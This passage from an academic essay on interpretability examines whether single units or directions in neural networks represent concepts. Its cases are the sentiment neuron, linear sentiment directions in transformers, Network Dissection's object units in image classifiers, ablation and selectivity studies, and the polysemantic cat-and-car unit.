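The hidden unit in Network A qualifies as a proxy under Boge's definition. Networks B and C also have proxies, because Boge says that a proxy need not be an interpretable part of the network, as long as the system's performance gives us reason to postulate it. The version without a hidden layer should have one too, since Boge would presumably grant a proxy for socio-economic status to a regression model with a term for it, and a proxy for persons to an automatic door with an electric eye, although people built those proxies in. Boge calls the definition deliberately permissive. It is too permissive for someone who wants to know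 whether a particular filter contains a spam signal, because any filter that sorts the eight possible messages correctly will have a proxy by this standard.

A second problem is that the definition does not specify what the proxy is a proxy for. On the eight messages, the concepts of spam and of a sales pitch from a stranger could lead to the same verdicts, and the unit in Network A would then play the role of both. We can separate them only by adding tasks on which they lead to different verdicts, such as the two copies of the shop's newsletter. A human assistant who knows that Ana subscribed and Ben did not will keep Ana's copy and throw away Ben's. A filter that receives only the text can't do this, so relative to the larger set of tasks it has no proxy for spam, though it may still have one for sales pitches. I think the useful part of Boge's proposal is the requirement to name T.

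Boge is mainly interested in proxies that networks develop without anyone putting them in. The spam verdict is a poor example, because people supply the label "spam" during training. The detectors for threats and greetings in the phishing study would be better examples, if they exist. To show that a network has such a proxy, Boge relies on experiments in which researchers switch off units and a specific ability disappears. Boge compares this to Alzheimer's disease, where a patient who misses an item in one task, such as naming it, tends to miss the same item when sorting or defining things. That pattern across several tasks suggests the loss of a concept. Ablating the unit in Network A completely destroys the network's ability to detect spam, but the network only sorts mail, so there is no second task in which to look for the same loss.

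## Sentiment: a single unit that tracks praise and complaint

The best-known unit that tracks an abstract property is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found it among the 4,096 units of a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The unit separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, although the network, unlike a spam filter, was trained without labels for the property, in this case sentiment.

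### Finding the unit

The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. Its single layer of units carries values from one character to the next and updates them at every step. The network uses these values to compute a probability for each possible next character. It trained for about a month on 82 million reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but a reviewer who has complained for three sentences is more likely to write "waste" than "wonderful", so tracking sentiment helps the network predict the text.

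Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the trained network, recorded all 4,096 values after the last character, and trained a linear probe on them. They used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the probe's weights to its error and pushes most of them to zero. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier system. A probe that learns from so few examples probably relies on few units, and when the researchers looked at its weights, one unit stood out from the rest.

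They then tested this unit alone on full-length film reviews from the website IMDB. A threshold on its value classified 92.30% of them correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Because half of these reviews are positive, an error rate of 7.7% means that the unit carries at least 0.61 of the one bit of information in the label. By the same calculation, all the units together carry at least 0.63. The single unit clearly meets Harding's information criterion. It also poses a difficulty for Freiesleben's argument that units supposed to represent concepts often respond only weakly to them.

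Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 and had the network write reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." One negative sample starts with "Great little item" before a complaint about attaching the item to a crib. The samples strongly suggest that the rest of the network responds to the unit, although the paper prints only a handful and gives no count of how often the tone changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the unit as a causal but incomplete model of the reviewer's emotion, because it affects the tone of the text without determining the next character.

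### Removing the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much accuracy a classifier loses without the sentiment unit. They ran the same network on four sets of reviews and trained a classifier on its final values three times, using all the units, all except the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each classifier got right.

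| Units available | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowers performance by at most 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units each, and most of them outperformed the sentiment unit. They concluded that, contrary to Radford and colleagues, a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the unit.

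The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Radford and colleagues wrote that a single number represents almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Their scores support this in the sense that the unit holds nearly all the sentiment information in the layer, but the other units could hold much of the same information.

Many weak units can together match one excellent unit. Suppose that a unit's activation averages 0.2 on positive reviews and −0.2 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Its sign then matches the review's sentiment only 58% of the time. The sum of 49 such units averages 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 on a positive review, but if the units vary independently, its standard deviation is only √49 = 7. The sign of the sum is right 92% of the time, about as often as the sentiment unit. Real units don't vary independently, so a network would need more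 of them.

This also explains how a unit can predict a property well while the network barely depends on it. If later computations take sentiment mostly from the spread-out copy, the unit is like a car's fuel gauge, which predicts well whether the car will run, although the car runs just as well without it. The sentiment unit is more than a gauge, because holding it at an extreme value changes the reviews the network generates. But that experiment doesn't measure how much the network relies on the unit in ordinary reading.

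We can't learn this from Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment either. They deleted the unit from the input of an outside classifier but didn't switch it off inside the language model, so it was still working while the model read each review. In a recurrent network, a unit's value at one step influences the other units at the next. Some of the sentiment information in the remaining 4,095 units may therefore have come from the unit they deleted.

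They also trained a new classifier after each deletion, which could learn to rely on substitutes. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), deleting a unit and then retraining shows whether the unit is necessary for learning something, while deleting it without retraining shows whether it is necessary for using what is already there. Without retraining, switching off the units most associated with the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) reduced the performance of the language model GPT-2 Small by 9.4%, while switching off random units did not reduce it. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the loss was only 0.8%. For the sentiment unit, the direct test would be to set it to zero and measure how much worse the network predicts the next character. Neither of the two papers on the unit reports this test.

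### Sentiment as a direction

Unlike Radford and colleagues' network, current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of one), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The layers read and write weighted combinations of the vector's entries, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, therefore looked for a direction in the residual stream that tracks sentiment.

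The 2023 preprint *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* uses sentences of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with either two positive or two negative words in the gaps. It compares five ways of getting a sentiment direction from the activations on the adjectives. The simplest subtracts the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another (1 means the same direction) and at most 0.024 with a random one. None of the five was concentrated in a few entries of the vector.

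To find out whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment part of the activations between a positive and a negative phrase. If a is the activation vector on one phrase, a′ the vector on the other and d the direction, with length 1, then the model continues with

a − (a·d)d + (a′·d)d

and everything about the phrase except its position along d stays the same. In a model called Pythia-1.4b, the best direction reversed the model's judgement on 53.5% of phrases from the Stanford Treebank, and a random direction did so on 0.6%. This is good evidence for Harding's third criterion, because the researchers made the model treat praise as complaint by giving it a wrong value for sentiment.

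The direction that reversed 53.5% of the judgements came from a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the model's output. A direction found by an ordinary linear probe reversed only 16.8%. Evidently, a direction can detect sentiment well without controlling it well, even when it is similar to one that does both.

The ablation results are stronger than any we have for the sentiment unit. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b. They tested only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% on the Treebank and to 57% on IMDB, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy on the Treebank to 82%, so the model apparently stores a summary of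 each clause at the comma that ends it.

Recent work suggests that the single direction does not fully capture sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative versions pointed the same way for every group of texts. But for an individual pair, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest depended on style, such as whether the text was formal or casual. Some of it must come from the different words in each pair, so the remainder is not all sentiment.

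In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested more strictly whether a model uses the sentiment information it contains. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen models. Probes given only a tweet's positions along these directions classified it as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing all eight directions at one layer lowered the models' own accuracy by 9.3 and 9.7 points, or about a quarter of their margin over guessing. Removing eight random directions lowered it by less than one point.

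However, the emotion directions also carry more of the activation than random ones do, so removing them changes the model more. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by removing only enough of the emotion component to match the change in the random case. The extra loss then shrank to 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film reviews it was about 0.6 points in both, which was not statistically significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. The sizes of the changes imply that the correction left roughly three-fifths of the emotion component in place in the smaller model and four-fifths in the larger, so these small losses don't show that the models hardly use the information. The corrected test shows whether emotion directions matter more than others for the same amount of disturbance. The uncorrected loss of more than nine points is a better guide to how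 much the models rely on emotion directions at that layer.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar ablation in three language models. Deleting a direction for positive and negative emotion made a classifier worse at reading sentiment from the models, while deleting random directions lowered its score by at most 0.88 points. As in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment, the classifier was separate from the models, so the result is weak evidence of what the models themselves use.

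### How common such units are

Radford and colleagues noticed their unit because a probe happened to put a large weight on it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for such units systematically in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use at most k units. They varied k from 256 down to 1 and looked for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models. One layer of the largest model has 16,384 units, which can form more than 700 billion sets of three, so trying every set is impractical. Their main method starts with the units whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. It then trains a probe, keeps the units with the largest weights, and repeats with fewer units each time.

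A successful probe with k = 1 means that a threshold on one unit sorts the test examples well, but the unit may also respond to other things. One unit identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the cases in which it was active. Most of the others were section headings, which were too rare among the test examples to lower the score. A failure with k = 1 is also ambiguous. A model might recognise a living female footballer through three separate units for being alive, being female and playing football, and a one-unit probe for the combination would then do badly.

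| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The text is French, Go code or a US patent | One unit each, active almost only in such text |
| A person plays a particular sport | Single units for several sports, which mostly respond to anything about the sport |
| The text contains "social security" | Single units respond to it but also to many unrelated phrases; the sum of three units separates it almost perfectly |
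| A statement is false | No single unit; 90% accuracy took about 1,024 units |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some properties of a whole passage, such as its language, are important enough that a model gives them their own unit, free of interference from other features. The sentiment of a review fits this description, especially in a network trained only on reviews. But they didn't search for sentiment, so we can't tell from their results whether Pythia models have a sentiment unit as well as a sentiment direction. They also chose the clearest examples to study further, so it is hard to estimate what share of properties have their own unit.

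A unit may track a property very clearly but have little effect on the model's predictions. Switching off the French unit in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 units, raised the prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, switching off a single unit raised that error by only 0.2%. A larger model may have more units that do part of the same job, so it can depend less on each one even when that unit is just as easy to interpret.

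*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that a few units dominate the expression of emotion. Switching off the two to four most important units in each layer sharply reduced it, and switching off many more had little further effect. But the experiment measured expression by how far the activations lay along an emotion direction, not by the text the model wrote.

### Attitude or evaluative words

Harding's third criterion also raises the question of what the unit would be wrong about. It might track the writer's attitude, or it might track evaluative words such as "wonderful" and "terrible". In most reviews the two agree, so an accuracy of 92% is compatible with either. Here are some invented reviews in which they come apart:

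| Review | Evaluative word | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a bad kettle at all." | negative | favourable |
| "Wonderful. It leaked on the first day." | positive | unfavourable |
| "My brother calls it a masterpiece. I want a refund." | positive | unfavourable |
| "I have bought four more for my family." | none | favourable |

Donnelly and Roegiest added one word to the end of each test review. On the Treebank, adding "Wonderful" lowered the accuracy of the classifier on all 4,096 units from 91.8% to 52.2%, and adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.2%. One word hardly affected accuracy on full-length IMDB reviews, but ten lowered it to about 50%. This suggests that the classifier responds to evaluative words, although the final words may have had extra influence because it used only the values after the last character, and Radford and colleagues had described their unit as an estimate of local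 sentiment. A classifier that averaged the values over the whole text stayed at 89% with either word. Both kinds of classifier misclassified some reviews without evaluative words, including one that compared a film to several famous writers and directors thrown into a blender.

Negation gives better evidence that the sentiment direction reflects more than the meaning of single words, at least in the later layers. Tigges and colleagues followed GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". In the early layers, "fail" and "doubt" were on the negative side of the direction, but several layers later they had moved to the positive side. This happened in 26 of 27 examples with the direction found by one method and in all 27 with the direction found by another. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes how models can do this by constructing a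 representation of "not Y" while suppressing the one for "Y".

But the same direction also takes extreme values on phrases such as "a speedy recovery" and "you a migraine". This suggests that it partly tracks whether the subject is pleasant, which often goes with the writer's attitude but is a different property. A doctor, for example, can write about migraines without complaining. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) kept the topic fixed and changed only whether the news was good or bad, and the models' responses changed sign. This rules out the possibility that the models were only detecting topics, but it doesn't separate pleasantness from attitude, because news can be pleasant or unpleasant whatever the writer thinks of it.

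The closest test for sarcasm is in *Emo-H2A*, where Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model's activations to control a robot's facial expression. To check whether the signal depended on more than the words of a remark, they put the same praise after a description of a good situation and after a description of a bad one, where it became sarcastic. On a scale from −1 to 1, the signal was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version, and about as low as for an openly negative remark in the same bad situation. The context therefore affected the signal, but the bad situation might have lowered it by itself, without the model recognizing sarcasm. Ruling this out would require sincere praise in a bad situation, such as praise for a plumber who did a good job on a flooded kitchen.

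Quoted praise requires a model to keep track of whose attitude it is. Radford and colleagues' unit has only one value at a time, so to end the review about the masterpiece with the right value, it would have to replace the brother's opinion with the writer's. A transformer has a vector for every token and can store both. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and the last sentence begins "Jack feels very". The model usually has to choose between "excited" and "nervous", and it relied about equally on the words describing each person's taste and on the punctuation after them. This shows that it can keep two people's attitudes apart, but not that it uses the sentiment direction to do so, because in these stories the researchers replaced all the information passed from those tokens, not only the part along the direction. Swapping just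 that part at the comma after "Jack loves parties" would test whether the direction matters.

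## Airplanes and lamps: units matched to objects in image classifiers

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares single units in several image classifiers with 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, airplanes, wood and the colour red, to find units that respond to a particular concept. Some of these networks sort photographs by scene, for instance into bedrooms and airfields. Their training labels don't mark which part of a bedroom is the lamp. If a unit responds to lamps anyway, that response probably developed because it helps the network recognise scenes.

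### How to match a unit with an object

The classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. It therefore produces a whole grid of activations for each image, called an activation map, and if the unit responds to lamps, the map should be high where the lamp is. Bau and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They collected images in which people had marked the regions that show each concept, mostly pixel by pixel.
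2. They ran every image through the network and recorded the unit's activation maps.
3. They set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
4. They enlarged each map to the size of its image and took the pixels above the threshold as the unit's active area.
5. They compared the active area with the marked region for each concept.

The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

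IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's active area covers 300 pixels, a lamp covers 200, and they overlap by 100. Together they cover 300 + 200 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. If they overlap by only 20 pixels, the IoU is 20/480, or about 0.042. The unit now misses 90% of the lamp, and 93% of its active area falls outside it. It still counts as a lamp detector because its IoU is above the paper's cut-off of 0.04.

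Bau and colleagues add up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so a unit can't qualify by matching a single lamp. They name each unit after the concept with which it has the highest IoU. A different cut-off would change the number of detectors in every network, but they report that it would not change which networks have more.

### What the units matched

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, on scenes and asked people to check the names given to its units. The raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people.

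| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colour units | Object units | Automatic name accepted | Human description accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

Units in the first layer mostly match colours, while those in the last mostly match objects. Newer networks matched more concepts than AlexNet, with ResNet matching the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of one VGG network matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

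The training task affects which units appear. Networks trained on scenes had more object units than networks trained to name objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, because its input had no colour. Units can also change during training. Two of AlexNet's units first responded to roads, but one later responded to cars and the other to airplanes. A road or runway is a cue for an airplane, so the airplane unit seems to have moved from responding to a cue towards responding to the object itself.

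The VGG network also had an airplane unit, number 150. The network's training categories included airfields, hangars and runways, but not airplanes, and some photographs in those categories have no airplane in them. The unit's IoU for airplanes was 0.09. Bau and colleagues used it to detect airplanes in ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs. They classified each image by whether the unit's highest activation passed a threshold, and were right 85.6% of the time, averaged over images with and without airplanes. A unit can therefore detect fairly well whether an object is present even if it outlines the object poorly.

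Even so, most images above that threshold would not show airplanes, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes. If the categories are the same size and the unit is wrong equally often on images with and without airplanes, only about one in 85 images above the threshold would show an airplane. For this reason, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that such units should not be called "object detectors".

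Gale and colleagues' main example is a unit in AlexNet that responds to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, but these were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the collection, and 72 other monarch images did not activate the unit at all. They report that with a threshold low enough to include most of the monarchs, more than 99% of the images above it show something else. They also examined the best bus units that Network Dissection had found in three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the units met earlier researchers' standard for object detectors, which required at least 75% of the top 60 images to show the same object.

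The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up fewer than 0.2% of the images. A unit that responded to 95% of the monarchs and only 5% of everything else would still be wrong about 97% of the images above its threshold. The missed butterflies are stronger evidence against calling the unit a monarch detector, but they don't appear in a list of the unit's top images, which is also what the human raters saw.

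### Mixing the units

Bau and colleagues tested whether almost any signal in AlexNet's last convolutional layer would match at least one of 1,197 concepts. They rotated the layer's activations, replacing each of the 256 units with a weighted mixture of all of them. This rotation can be exactly undone.

Suppose one unit has an activation of 4 on lamps and 0 on beds, and another has 0 on lamps and 4 on beds. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum is about 2.8 on both lamps and beds, while the difference is about 2.8 on lamps and −2.8 on beds. Neither new unit responds only to beds, but the next layer could recover the original activations by mixing the new ones.

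After a random rotation of all 256 units, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. The rotated layer was still almost as useful for recognising scenes. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones.

This is good evidence that the units are a special set of directions in this network, probably because the step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately, so a mixture of units is not interchangeable with a unit. But random mixtures are a weak comparison. A direction chosen to detect lamps might do better than any unit, so the test doesn't show that a single unit is the best direction for lamps. A fifth as many concepts still had a match among random mixtures, so some of the original matches may be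 luck.

### Switching units off

An IoU score is evidence that a unit carries information about an object, but not that the network uses it. The early ablation studies seemed to show that it often doesn't. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one of the network's output categories:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

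Here m is the unit's average activation on the category that activates it most, and r is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on its best category and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, selectivity correlated only weakly with the damage (0.095). In one that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

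Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, pointed out that overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one category. If a network has 365 categories of equal size and loses 50 points of accuracy on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. They repeated the ablations on AlexNet and measured accuracy for each category. Switching off a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Switching off a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category when switched off.

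The largest of 365 losses will be large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per category. But chance would not explain why the affected categories fit the units so well. For example, the waterfall unit also mattered for fountains and hot springs. Switching off random mixtures of units did less damage to any one category than switching off individual units. This result supports the rotation test with evidence about what the network uses.

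The two studies are compatible, because a unit can matter a lot for bedrooms and hardly at all on average. But a highly selective unit may not matter even for its own category. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that covers both studies, reports a relatively weak correlation (about 0.22 in magnitude) between selectivity and the largest loss in any category. Some highly selective units were critical for a category, but many were unimportant.

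Bau and colleagues' 2020 study removed units in groups. They ranked the 512 units in VGG's last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for a category, using the training images, and measured the effect of removing them on other images. For each category, the network had to distinguish its images from all others, with guessing at 50%. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
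|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, all things one would expect to find there. Across all the categories, removing the 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network evidently relies on a small group of units for each scene.

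These experiments test whether the snow unit matters for recognising ski resorts. Because the network has no output for snow, they don't test whether it can still recognise snow with the unit switched off. A more direct test would switch off the airplane units and compare how much accuracy the network loses on photographs of airfields with and without airplanes. If the units signal airplanes, the loss should be much larger on the photographs with airplanes.

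There is also some evidence on Harding's third criterion, that a representation can be wrong. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort in a way people could not see, and the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active where there were no such objects. It is natural to say that the bed unit was wrong about the photograph, and its error helps explain why the network misclassified it.

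### Freiesleben's case against single units

Freiesleben thinks that Network Dissection is impressive as a story but weak in its details. The best units in the paper's examples have an IoU of about 0.3, and the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low. In ResNet, as many as 37 units match "airplane". Freiesleben reads the ablation study as showing that removing a unit lowers performance on a category by about 8% on average, although the loss reached 50% in one extreme case.

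The criticism of the cut-off is fair, because a unit can pass while most of its active area lies outside the object, as in the lamp example. However, an IoU of 0.3 is better than it sounds. Two regions of equal size with that score share 46% of their area. The method also limits how high the score can go, because every unit's active area is 0.5% of all positions. If a kind of object fills 5% of the pixels, a unit whose active area lies entirely on such objects will have an IoU of only about 0.1. In 2020, Bau and colleagues marked the objects in their images with a network that other researchers had trained for that task, and its average IoU on objects is 0.234. That average includes many difficult objects, while Freiesleben's 0.3 comes from the best units, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are still some evidence that the units' scores are low partly because outlining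 objects is hard.

The 37 airplane units conflict with the expectation that each concept has one unit. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* also lists airplanes as the most frequent match in ResNet trained on scenes. Freiesleben infers from the small effects of single ablations that removing all 37 would probably reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly.

This inference doesn't follow, because the units may be able to replace one another. If a network reports an airplane whenever any of three units is active, and all three respond to every airplane, then removing one or two of them has no effect, but removing all three leaves the network unable to report any airplanes. In AlexNet, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing five well-chosen units reduced performance on a category by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%.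 They seem to have chosen the units and measured the losses on the same images, which exaggerates the losses somewhat, but the 2020 study avoided this and found the same pattern. None of these studies removed all the airplane units from ResNet, so Freiesleben's prediction remains untested.

Redundancy counts against the claim that one particular unit is the network's airplane signal, but not against representation in general. Kidneys filter blood, even though a person can lose one and stay healthy. Freiesleben's definition allows a group of units to represent a concept, so a group of 37 could qualify even if none of its members does.

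The 37 units may also respond to different things. One might respond to tail fins and another to jets in the sky, and both would get the label "airplane" if the list of concepts had nothing closer. One of GoogLeNet's two best airplane units responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. According to Bau and colleagues' project page, that unit's IoU for airplanes is 0.144, far above the cut-off. If many of the 37 are like this, "airplane" only roughly describes each one, although together they might still identify airplanes well.

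Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that dropout, a common training technique, forces a network to spread its representations over many units. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Results from Zhou, Sun and colleagues support this argument. When they applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit did much less damage, and fewer units matched a concept. But Morcos and colleagues note that a network can also withstand dropout by copying the same information to several units. In that case dropout would produce more airplane units, each with a smaller effect.

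An image generator allows a more direct test of a group of units, because the objects appear in its output. Bau and colleagues (2020) took a network that generates pictures of churches and switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky. The tree units therefore help produce trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute too.

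Freiesleben's conclusion is therefore right about most single units but is less informative about small groups. The bed and waterfall units come closest to exceptions, since removing either one does specific damage. But they are not strictly dedicated units, because the network still recognises many bedrooms and waterfalls without them.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the formula that training minimises:

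loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards the network for selective units, and a negative α penalises it for them. In the network ResNet18, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy near its original level. A smaller network lost only about 2% of its accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% in the worst case.

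The penalty applies only to single units, so training could shift the selective signals to other directions. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the most selective weighted combinations of units, and found that these had become less selective too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the penalty made little difference to them. This is expected because an accurate classifier needs such directions near its output, as the spam filters did.

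These results show that a network can classify images well without many category-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Similarly, Network A depends on its spam unit, even though a spam filter can work without one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units appear early in training and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. Selective units may help a network learn even if it depends on them less afterwards.

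The selectivity index also measures something different from what Network Dissection measures. Suppose half of a network's scene categories contain trees, and a unit responds perfectly to trees, with an average activation of 4 in those categories and 0 in the others. Its average over all the categories except its best one is about 2, so its selectivity is only (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33. Bau and colleagues (2020) found that units that matter for many categories match concepts better than units that matter for one or none. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring, but this could be true of selectivity for output categories and still not apply to units for snow or beds.

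### Naming units automatically

Network Dissection names units automatically, but its first version needed images that people had labelled by hand. The 2020 version uses another neural network to mark the objects, so researchers can test units on new images, including generated ones. This network can mark 335 kinds of object and many more object parts.

Two networks trained on photographs may learn the same cues, which can bias the results when one is used to name the units of the other. If the network that marks objects tends to include a patch of runway when it marks an airplane, a unit that responds partly to runways will get too high a score for airplanes. Images labelled by hand don't have this problem, so it would be useful to check a sample of the automatic names against them.

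A unit's name is also more convincing if it predicts what happens when someone removes the unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 scene categories would lose the most accuracy without a given unit, based on how well the unit matched each concept. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others, which had started from different random weights. It was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess. A unit's matches can therefore tell us a good deal about what it does in the network, although the classifier was still wrong for most units.

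## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Network Dissection labels each unit with only the concept it matches best, so the labels can't show that a unit responds to two unrelated things. The most famous unit said to do so is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that this unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, none of which covers both cats and cars, so it is unclear what such a unit would be for.

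A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Unit 4e:55 was the standard example of a polysemantic unit until October 2026, when Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, rejected that interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this and the other standard examples, and that they can understand most units in current models one at a time.

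### Pictures, photographs and weights

One way to study a unit is to make an image that activates it as strongly as possible, which is called activation maximisation. A program starts from random noise and computes how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

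Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation, and η is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed. Unlike Network Dissection, this method needs no list of concepts, so it can find something that nobody thought to list.

However, the image that activates a unit most may not resemble anything real. For the spam unit with weights of 2 for "free", 1 for links and −3 for a known sender, the same procedure would produce an email from a stranger with thousands of links and thousands of uses of "free". For images, it tends to produce fine patterns that look like noise, so researchers shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours patterns that survive such changes. A single image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. If a unit reaches 10 on cats and 9 on cars, the procedure may produce only cats. Researchers therefore generate several images at once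 and score them partly on how much they differ. For unit 4e:55, the results included cat faces and car fronts.

Researchers also look at the photographs that activate the unit most. These are real images, but each contains many things, and the top photographs reveal little about weaker activations, as the monarch butterfly unit showed.

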